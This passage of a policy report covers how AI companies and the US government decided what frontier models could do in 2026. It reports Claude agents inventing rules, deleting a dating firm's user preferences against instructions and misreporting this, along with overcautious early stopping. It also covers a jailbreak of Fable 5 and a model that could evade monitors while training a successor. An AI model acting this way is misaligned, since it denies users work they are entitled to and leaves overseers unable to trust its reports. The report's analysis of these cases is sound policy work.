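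Anthropic had also restricted a competitor earlier, in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI's technical staff had violated Anthropic's terms by using its programming tools before the release of GPT-5. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of the reporting, adds that Anthropic still let OpenAI use Claude for evaluation and safety work. OpenAI replied that its use was normal in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had already said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, which is an ordinary commercial reason that doesn't depend on safety concerns.

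#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". Under the system card it revised on 11 June, requests that trigger the restriction get the same visible fallback as those in biology and cybersecurity.

The company hid the restriction partly to save time, because an equally narrow but visible one would have taken longer to build. The desire to launch quickly also led to overly broad restrictions in biology.

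Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Customers can now see what they are losing and buy another model for that work. The disclosure also protects outside researchers from measuring a deliberately weakened answer and reporting it as the limit of Fable 5's ability.

With Fable 5.2, Anthropic instead limited some AI research skills during training, and announced this. This is a little closer to what Howard wanted, because a limit in the weights also applies to Anthropic's researchers if they use the same model. However, they could still have another model without the limit.

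### Blocks on distillation

Developers also have both safety and commercial reasons to block distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, and a rival can use distillation to get some of the same abilities for much less than they cost to develop, then win customers with a cheaper product. Either reason alone would make a developer want to block it.

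In June, Anthropic emphasised the danger of competitors in authoritarian countries copying Claude. By November it was describing illicit distillation as an industrial-scale activity. Anthropic claimed, according to Help Net Security, that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It also extended preserved thinking, which stops customers from editing Claude's earlier messages in a conversation, to all API accounts. Distillers had edited those messages to extract the model's reasoning.

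The 90% to 99% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic can count only the distillers it has detected. Those who spread their requests over many ordinary-looking accounts may be missing from it both before and after. The blocks may also harm honest customers. For instance, a company that uses Claude to label thousands of documents sends long runs of similar requests, which a classifier could flag as distillation. Anthropic's published figures on the reduction in blocks cover cybersecurity and biology, but not false positives for distillation.

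Futurism calls Anthropic's complaints about distillation hypocritical, since the company trained its own models on copyrighted material from the internet. This criticism is about fairness and doesn't refute the safety reason for opposing distillation, because a copy of Fable 5 without safeguards would be just as dangerous however Anthropic got its training data.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

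In late November, developers began claiming that Claude was secretly sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) includes two of the best-known accusations.

The first came from Astropulse, an artist who makes image models for pixel art. He said that a model Claude had helped him build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He also said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training down and built something other than what it had described.

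Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, asked Gemini Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. According to its report, Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating IQ.

Kozloski then published a timeline based on Claude's logs, the company's messages and its code history. In his account, Keeper's machine-learning lead had asked to keep every preference about looks unless doing so hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents called ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another soon did the same with skin tone. Claude told an engineer that the preferences would stay, but an agent later deleted them. About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Some also lost unrelated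 preferences, because the code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone.

Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder whose LinkedIn profile lists contract work for Anthropic, made the broader accusation that Claude worked at every step against people who used it for AI research. Punto Informatico's *Claude sabota il lavoro degli utenti?* reports that he wrote an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" to keep his work away from Claude.

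Edwin Arbus, who handles Anthropic's communication with its users, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work or that it degraded Claude's answers about AI while Claude was writing them. He acknowledged that Anthropic had done this for Fable 5's first two days, and called it a mistake. He confirmed that the company had limited Fable 5.2's ability in AI research, but said this was different from interfering with a customer's project.

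He attributed the complaints to excessive caution, saying that during long tasks Claude makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it won't do things it is allowed to do. He said Anthropic had seen this in its own work, including with Opus 5.5, which did not have the latest changes to training. Infobae reports that the company was working on a correction but gave no date. In the meantime, Anthropic advised customers to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

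In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, sometimes left work unfinished. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news article, reports the figures from the system card. On open-ended research tasks, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left achievable work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software around the model reduced these early stops.

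Anthropic has documented or admitted the two days of hidden restriction in June, the limits it trained into Fable 5.2, and a tendency to stop too soon. The claim that it has trained Claude to ruin competitors' projects remains an allegation, and the published cases are weak evidence for it.

Keeper's case is the most detailed, but it concerns dating preferences. The code change lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author, so the limits in Fable 5.2 can't explain the change. If the timeline is accurate, Claude misreported what it had done, which is serious for any customer. The case also fits Arbus's explanation fairly well, since one agent invented a rule and later agents treated it as binding.

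Astropulse compared two projects that differed in many ways, any of which could explain the result. Kozloski's question to Gemini Neon contained the accusation, which may have influenced the answer. Claude's confessions are also weak evidence because, as the developer Drew Breunig pointed out, a model will almost always apologise after a long and disappointing session, even when it made the right choice. He also thought that Anthropic had lost credibility with people working at the leading edge of AI development.

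In June, Anthropic had deliberately given some customers worse answers without telling them, which made the denial harder to believe. Arbus asked people with unfinished tasks to send in their session identifiers so that the company could investigate, but that meant Anthropic would be examining the evidence against itself.

An outside group could test the allegation more fairly by giving Claude and a rival model the same machine-learning projects many times, together with equally hard projects unrelated to AI. People would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Claude's extra failures should be concentrated in the machine-learning projects if it is sabotaging potential competitors, but should appear in long tasks of every kind if it is merely too cautious. Opus 5.5 would be a better model to test than Fable 5.2, whose scores on AI research would also reflect the limits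 Anthropic has announced.

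## The criticism that companies are making a public decision

Some critics think that no company should decide how much of a dangerous model to release, however well it behaves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risks fall partly on people who never chose to use the model, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with its help.
2. The benefits that a restriction withholds also matter to people who aren't customers, such as patients waiting for a drug.
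3. The company has money at stake in the answer.
4. The people affected have no way to contest it.
5. A public body should therefore make such decisions, or at least review them.

Few people would dispute the claims about risks, benefits and money. When Anthropic (2026) published a survey of public opinion in June, it wrote that the companies building AI shouldn't be the only ones to set its direction.

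The claim that people can't contest the decision is true of outsiders and largely true of customers. A customer can complain about a blocked question, and a security firm that fails Anthropic's vetting can reapply, but Anthropic decides the outcome in both cases. People who aren't customers don't have even those options. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) says the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides impartial oversight, but the public doesn't choose the trustees.

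Critics need a further argument to show that a public body should make the decision instead. They could argue that it would decide better, but they would have to show that an agency could outdo Anthropic or OpenAI. They could also argue that people exposed to a serious risk are entitled to a say in it, even if the decision is no better. This second argument doesn't depend on the agency's skill, but it raises the question of how much worse a decision people should accept in return for having a say.

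### Releasing too much and withholding too much

People who want to take the decision away from companies often disagree about what the decision should be. Some think the companies go too far. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that letting a few unencumbered companies race for market share and investors' money invites the worst outcomes. He believes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincerely worried about the dangers but puts his commercial ambitions first. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote in September, two months before Anthropic listed its shares.

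Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. His complaint extends beyond release, since a company could break such a law just by building a model. Protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing were also worried about work inside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 of them called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

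Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the nonprofit Jackson Laboratory, made the opposite complaint. Fable 5 kept blocking his questions in June, and he told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the report carried by Mint, that it was a "nightmare scenario" that "one company can decide what questions we are allowed to ask". Unutmaz could get his answers through Anthropic's vetted access for life scientists, but Anthropic would still decide whether he qualified.

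A public body couldn't satisfy both sides. If it were strict enough for Casar, Unutmaz would probably lose more than he did in June. Officials may also be more cautious than a company, because the public will blame them for an attack and will rarely hear about research that didn't happen. Unutmaz might then get the same refusal from an agency, though he could appeal to a court or vote against the government responsible. That would be an improvement if he objects mainly to the company's power to block, rather than to the blocking itself.

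### Knowledge and speed

A developer can reply that nobody else knows enough about its model or can act quickly enough. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. In September he argued that companies should also set voluntary standards together because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he was already calling for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports, so he wasn't arguing that companies should keep the decision.

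The developer knows the most about its own classifiers and customers, but it can share much of that knowledge. SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals and reported it within four days of getting access to the model.

When a developer chooses between a looser and a stricter classifier setting, its engineers are the best judges of how many dangerous requests each setting would stop and how many harmless ones it would interrupt. But they have no special knowledge of whether the extra protection justifies the extra interruptions, because that is a value judgment about how to weigh one group's safety against another group's work.

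The objection about speed is harder to answer. In the invented example used earlier, a restricted release was worth $8 million a day more than waiting, so a 30-day review of a sound release would cost $240 million. Suppose that one planned release in 20 would do $10 billion more harm than good, and that reviewers catch half of these. Each review would then prevent an average of $250 million in net harm, while delays to sound releases would cost an average of $228 million, so the review would be barely worth having. A 60-day review would not be worth having, because the average cost of delays would rise to $456 million.

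An agency could reduce this drawback by reviewing only models that are much more dangerous than existing ones, or by letting a company release a model first and recalling it if necessary. In June Anthropic proposed giving governments the power to block or recall dangerous models. But a recall comes too late if a single answer has already given somebody the information they needed to cause harm.

### Whether markets and courts already provide a check

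Another reply is that dissatisfied customers can switch to another company. This partly answers Unutmaz, who could take a question about cancer to another company's model. It doesn't help the hospital's patients, who can't protect themselves by switching products because the attacker is the one using the model. Competition may even increase their risk, since customers who want fewer restrictions are the most likely to leave. The market is therefore a better check on companies that withhold too much than on companies that release too much.

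Companies in other industries also decide how safe to make their products. A car maker, for instance, chooses the strength of a door, but the car has to meet crash standards that the maker didn't write, and an injured pedestrian can sue. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants safety rules for the leading AI companies to be compulsory, as they are in aviation and medicines.

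He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they obey every AI law. He thinks liability is not enough by itself, and thezvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf thinks existing law could do more, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to lead, could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable.

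The comparison with cars supports letting companies choose within limits that somebody else sets, but standards and lawsuits would work less well against the worst misuse of AI. Such misuse would be rare and hard to trace to a particular model, whereas car crashes are common enough for regulators to learn from the statistics, and a victim usually knows which car was involved.

### Whether a public body would do better

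According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's plans would fail if the regulator did. Le Pogam says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules meant for a few rich companies would end up being written by those companies and would keep newcomers out.

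Karpf wants more government enforcement than Le Pogam does, but he also worries about regulatory capture. He thinks the regulation that Amodei favours would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. If both are right about the risk of capture, the design of the public body matters a great deal. A regulator that publishes its reasons and must defend them in court is harder to capture than one that negotiates privately with three companies. The companies already make the decision, so even a captured regulator would leave the public no worse off in that respect, but it could still do damage by giving their decision official approval or by blocking smaller competitors.

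### Asking the public

Anthropic has begun to ask people what they think about AI. The first round of its survey, the Anthropic Public Record, covered 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov ran it online between 1 November and 11 December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic published the results on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5.

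The survey covered people's hopes and fears about AI, its use at work, and what they wanted from governments and companies. One question asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
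| AI companies | 15% |

These answers support the critics' view that companies lack public consent, but they don't show much enthusiasm for the government either. Although 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, a majority wanted it to have more than a minimal role in only two of eight areas, privacy and child safety. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put legal liability for companies among their top three choices, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

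The survey also gives Unutmaz some support. When respondents named their top three hopes for AI, 48% included curing diseases, more than chose anything else. At launch, Fable 5 blocked more in biology than in any other field.

Anthropic does not report that the survey changed any release decision. It wasn't designed to do so, and the respondents answered nearly four months before the company announced Mythos Preview. Nobody asked them whether they would accept a broad block on biology questions to get a stronger model sooner. A developer could ask that and give people estimates of how many attacks each option would stop and how many harmless questions it would block.

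Anthropic's other consultations have also been general. It has interviewed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and held dozens of focus groups. In July it invited the public to send in hard questions, such as "Who decides the rules for AI?", and promised to report the specific actions it took in response. Outsiders who complained after the launch did get one restriction changed in June, when Anthropic stopped hiding its limits on help with AI development.

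### Amodei's proposals

The survey's respondents trusted independent experts most, and such experts are central to the plan Amodei (2026) set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and said the extra time would also help public deliberation, because "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

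His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

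The embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and can rely on the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

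Early experience supports part of this criticism. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access, but thezvi reports that neither has provided everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A company that controls access can restrict it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Evaluators are still useful even if they can't stop a release, because they may find problems that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about.

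Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November and outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of a leading model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
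- Every leading company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set thresholds of ability beyond which a company couldn't train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety.

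A public body with the power to block a model would make the final decision, as the critics demand, whereas embedded evaluators would only check the company's decision. Amodei named no specific thresholds, and thezvi doubts that the required tests and audits would have any effect unless someone specifies what happens after a bad result.

Amodei also described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. It had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had begun testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it had also put off the general release of some models until it could better detect and prevent misuse.

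Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October share prospectus. *Same Song, New Ticker* takes this as evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Legally required disclosures can therefore be more credible than voluntary announcements.

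### Patel's amendment

Because Anthropic has decided to delay some releases, its staff may have better models than its customers for some time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to this. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he supports the waiting period but would also bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using the model for at least 90 days.

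The three versions of the rule would have very different effects. Suppose a company needs 60 days after training to prepare a model for public release:

| Rule | When the wait starts | Earliest use in building a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | End of training | Day 14 |
| Amodei's proposed law | End of training | Day 60 to 90 |
| Patel's amendment | Public release | Day 150 |

Patel thinks companies should take the time to build classifiers and monitors before releasing a model. He also accepts that the public version might refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. Under his rule, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

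He argues that using an untrustworthy model to build its successor is more dangerous than selling it. He compares a company that keeps such a model for internal use to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer make a biological weapon, the company can't rely on them to catch it tampering with the next model's training data or leaving a way for that model to escape. The next model will also be able to do everything the current one can, and more.

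Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. A public release takes work on safeguards, legal questions and everyday skills such as making slides, none of which helps a company build its next model. Meanwhile, income from customers matters less if the company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. He cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness estimating that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

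Faster progress would widen the gap even if the delay stayed the same. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, a model three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable. If it doubles every two months, a model with the same lead is about 2.8 times as capable.

Patel's comparison works best for faults in the model itself. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorised scope would matter at least as much in a data centre where the model was helping to train another one. The comparison is less convincing when a company fears misuse by its customers. In April, Anthropic worried that strangers would use Mythos Preview to attack computers, but that was no reason to suspect its own engineers. A public model has to resist millions of anonymous users, some of them criminals, and a company mostly doesn't have that problem with its own staff. This weakens Patel's claim that the problems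 a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found the essay very convincing overall but doubted that 90 trouble-free days of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe for building successors. This is the best objection, and Patel's concessions strengthen it. If the public version refuses advanced AI research, the public never tests the model on the work that worries him most. The public version may also have classifiers that the internal one lacks. A model that behaved well everywhere except when training its successor could pass the 90 days without trouble.

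Public use would still reveal more general faults, such as a tendency to ignore instructions, because customers would give the model far more varied tasks than a test team could. It would also show the public and governments how capable the models had become, which Patel counts among the main benefits. But only someone with access to the internal version could check how it behaves in AI research, so his amendment would need to be combined with embedded evaluators.

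The rule would also change the company's incentives, because each day spent on safeguards would delay its research as well as its sales. That would give the company a reason to release too soon, exposing people outside it to more risk, but also a reason to start work on the safeguards earlier than Anthropic did for Fable 5. A regulator with the power to block unsafe releases would make an earlier start more likely.

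Patel's amendment would still let the company decide when to release a model and how heavily to restrict it. Under it, Unutmaz would have got access to the model Anthropic's own researchers were using, but the classifiers could still have blocked his questions about cancer.

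## What happened when governments took part in the decision

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of two leading models. It ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and two weeks later it helped decide which customers could try OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Until then it had mostly tested models that companies chose to show it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body, did the testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, when the three companies agreed to provide models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

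### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

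The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and a public one. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The review therefore has little bearing on biology, where Fable 5's restrictions were broadest.

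Trump's order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But it leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the arrangement voluntary in form but noted how much official machinery it created. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warned that it might prove close to mandatory, because a company that declined to take part could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under other laws.

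### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

The legal basis was export control, which usually restricts the goods and technology that leave a country. US rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, so a Canadian engineer in Boston on a temporary visa was in much the same position as one in Toronto. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.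 Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security but gave no specifics in the letter. Anthropic said officials had described the evidence only orally. As the company understood it, someone had got past Fable 5's restrictions by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do comparable work.

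This account left out the exploit that Fable 5 wrote for the Amazon researchers, which Poireault mentioned when the model returned. The company that wanted the order lifted had given the fullest public account of the evidence, and readers had no official version to compare it with.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook's parent company, was one of many specialists who criticised the order. He had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in his industry thought the order had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

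The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official called the company reckless in its response to the problem and unwilling to address the government's concerns. If that is true, it is a reason to use compulsion, because a voluntary process can't force a company to fix a fault. But the official spoke anonymously, and the two sides were already in dispute. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell how much of the decision was based on technical concerns.

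#### When a suspension is worth its cost

The order can be judged using the invented example from earlier in the report, in which a restricted release brings customers $9 million a day and causes $1 million of expected harm. Suspending that release makes sense only if new evidence raises the expected harm above $9 million. If Stamos was right that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the jailbreak barely changed the expected harm.

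On 12 June, however, officials may not have known that. Suppose they saw a 10% chance that the jailbreak would unlock all of the model's hacking abilities and cause $200 million of expected harm a day, and a 90% chance that it would change nothing. The expected harm would be $20.9 million a day, and it would be right to suspend the model until someone had checked the jailbreak. If the check showed that the jailbreak was minor, each additional day offline would cost $8 million.

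A government can therefore be justified in acting for a few days on weak evidence, but it needs much better evidence to act for 19 days, which would cost $152 million in the example.

### What ended the suspension

Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, came back before Fable 5, the public version. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that his letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, which stayed offline. This makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the model, since Anthropic knew the identity of every Mythos customer but not of every Fable customer.

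Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports or deemed exports of either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

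It's unclear which of these changes mattered most. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets credited industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but that the government gave no such explanation. The article also mentions an unconfirmed, anonymous claim that officials feared a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

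The reported conditions had no measurable standard, such as the share of attacks that a classifier must stop. Another developer would have learned that a jailbreak can lead to a product being taken off the market, but not how serious the jailbreak has to be. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, no company could release a new model, because no developer can prevent them all. This argument is persuasive if the standard doesn't depend on what the jailbreak lets people do. A standard based on uplift would avoid the problem by allowing jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new.

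Anthropic began drafting a common way to grade how severe a jailbreak is and decide how a developer should respond, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, although the companies writing it would also have to follow it.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. The administration had asked the company to delay the full launch. OpenAI had shown officials the model's abilities and its release plans, and chief executive Sam Altman had spoken to Lutnick two days earlier.

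About 20 organisations got access, and OpenAI didn't name them. NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg report that the government had approved their names. TechCentral, carrying a Reuters report, wrote only that OpenAI had shared their details with the authorities. Altman's public complaint fits the Bloomberg version better, since it suggests that OpenAI needed the government's permission. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

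OpenAI also objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It accepted the delay as a short-term step because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. The public launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman was distinguishing between what a public version may do and who may use a fuller one. Safety tests help with the first choice. Officials who choose among customers also decide which firms gain an advantage over their rivals, and testing the model can't establish whether one bank deserves access before another. Officials could still have a good security reason for choosing, because an agency may know of a company's ties to a foreign intelligence service that OpenAI doesn't know about.

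Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were making the choice company by company. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. The complaint also applies to OpenAI, which picks its own customers for the Daybreak programme. Government selection worries people more partly because a firm the government rejects may be shut out of every leading model, whereas one that OpenAI rejects can try Anthropic.

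Officials can have conflicts of interest too. O'Brien reports that Trump has floated the idea of the government owning a stake in leading AI companies. If it did, the officials who review a model would work for a part-owner of the company that developed it.

The GPT-5.6 preview disrupted customers much less than the Fable suspension because it came before the launch, when nobody had yet built a product on the model. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and automated workflows for anything that still called it. Unlike a withdrawal, a review before release postpones a benefit without the risk of breaking something that customers rely on.

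OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that voluntary review works. Two weeks earlier, the government had used an export order to take down the flagship model of OpenAI's main competitor, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree whether or not it thought the request was sensible.

### How the voluntary framework has worked

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with selected companies at the White House three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

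What outsiders know comes mainly from people familiar with the meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives the fullest description:

- The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
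- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it.
- The government holds the model in a high-security environment, and the company may have to limit its own staff's access during the review.
- Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework.

Limiting staff access would extend the review beyond public products, because a company could not freely use the model for its own research while officials examined it. This would partly achieve what Amodei and Patel later proposed.

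The gap for published weights is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights after release. But Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models, and a voluntary American review would probably not cover those models.

Critics with many different political views attacked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasons for a result. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described the process as licensing in all but name.

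In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and that the organisations thought secrecy entrenched the biggest companies. A large developer that knows the rules can prepare for a review while it is still training a model, which gives it an advantage over newcomers who have to guess what the rules are.

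There are good reasons to keep the test questions, and perhaps the threshold, secret. Attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability which skills worry the government most, and a developer could train its model to score low. These reasons don't justify keeping the public from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can object.

Outsiders can't assess how well the framework has worked because secrecy hides which models officials reviewed, what they found and whether any developer changed a release as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models in September and November, but the framework gives the public no way to learn what part it played.

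#### The testing centre

The government's technical staff had fewer resources and less independence than the task required. CAISI received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI's search for Linux flaws using GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million, so CAISI's entire annual budget would have paid for about eight such projects.

The centre also lacked a permanent leader. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job in April after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. His successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

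The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and brought it closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, critics fear that politicians could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the centre may gain influence and money.

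The second view has some merit, since a body that nobody listens to can't protect anyone. But the centre's main contribution in June was an outside opinion on whether Anthropic's repair worked. That opinion is worth less if readers suspect that the White House could have changed it. Publishing the test results would be the simplest way to reassure them.

### What the law lets a public body decide

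Most of the new laws on advanced AI require companies to explain or check what they do. Few allow a public body to decide how capable the public version of a model may be. The main American and European measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | May a public body decide how capable a public model is? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Yes, after finding a breach or a serious risk |
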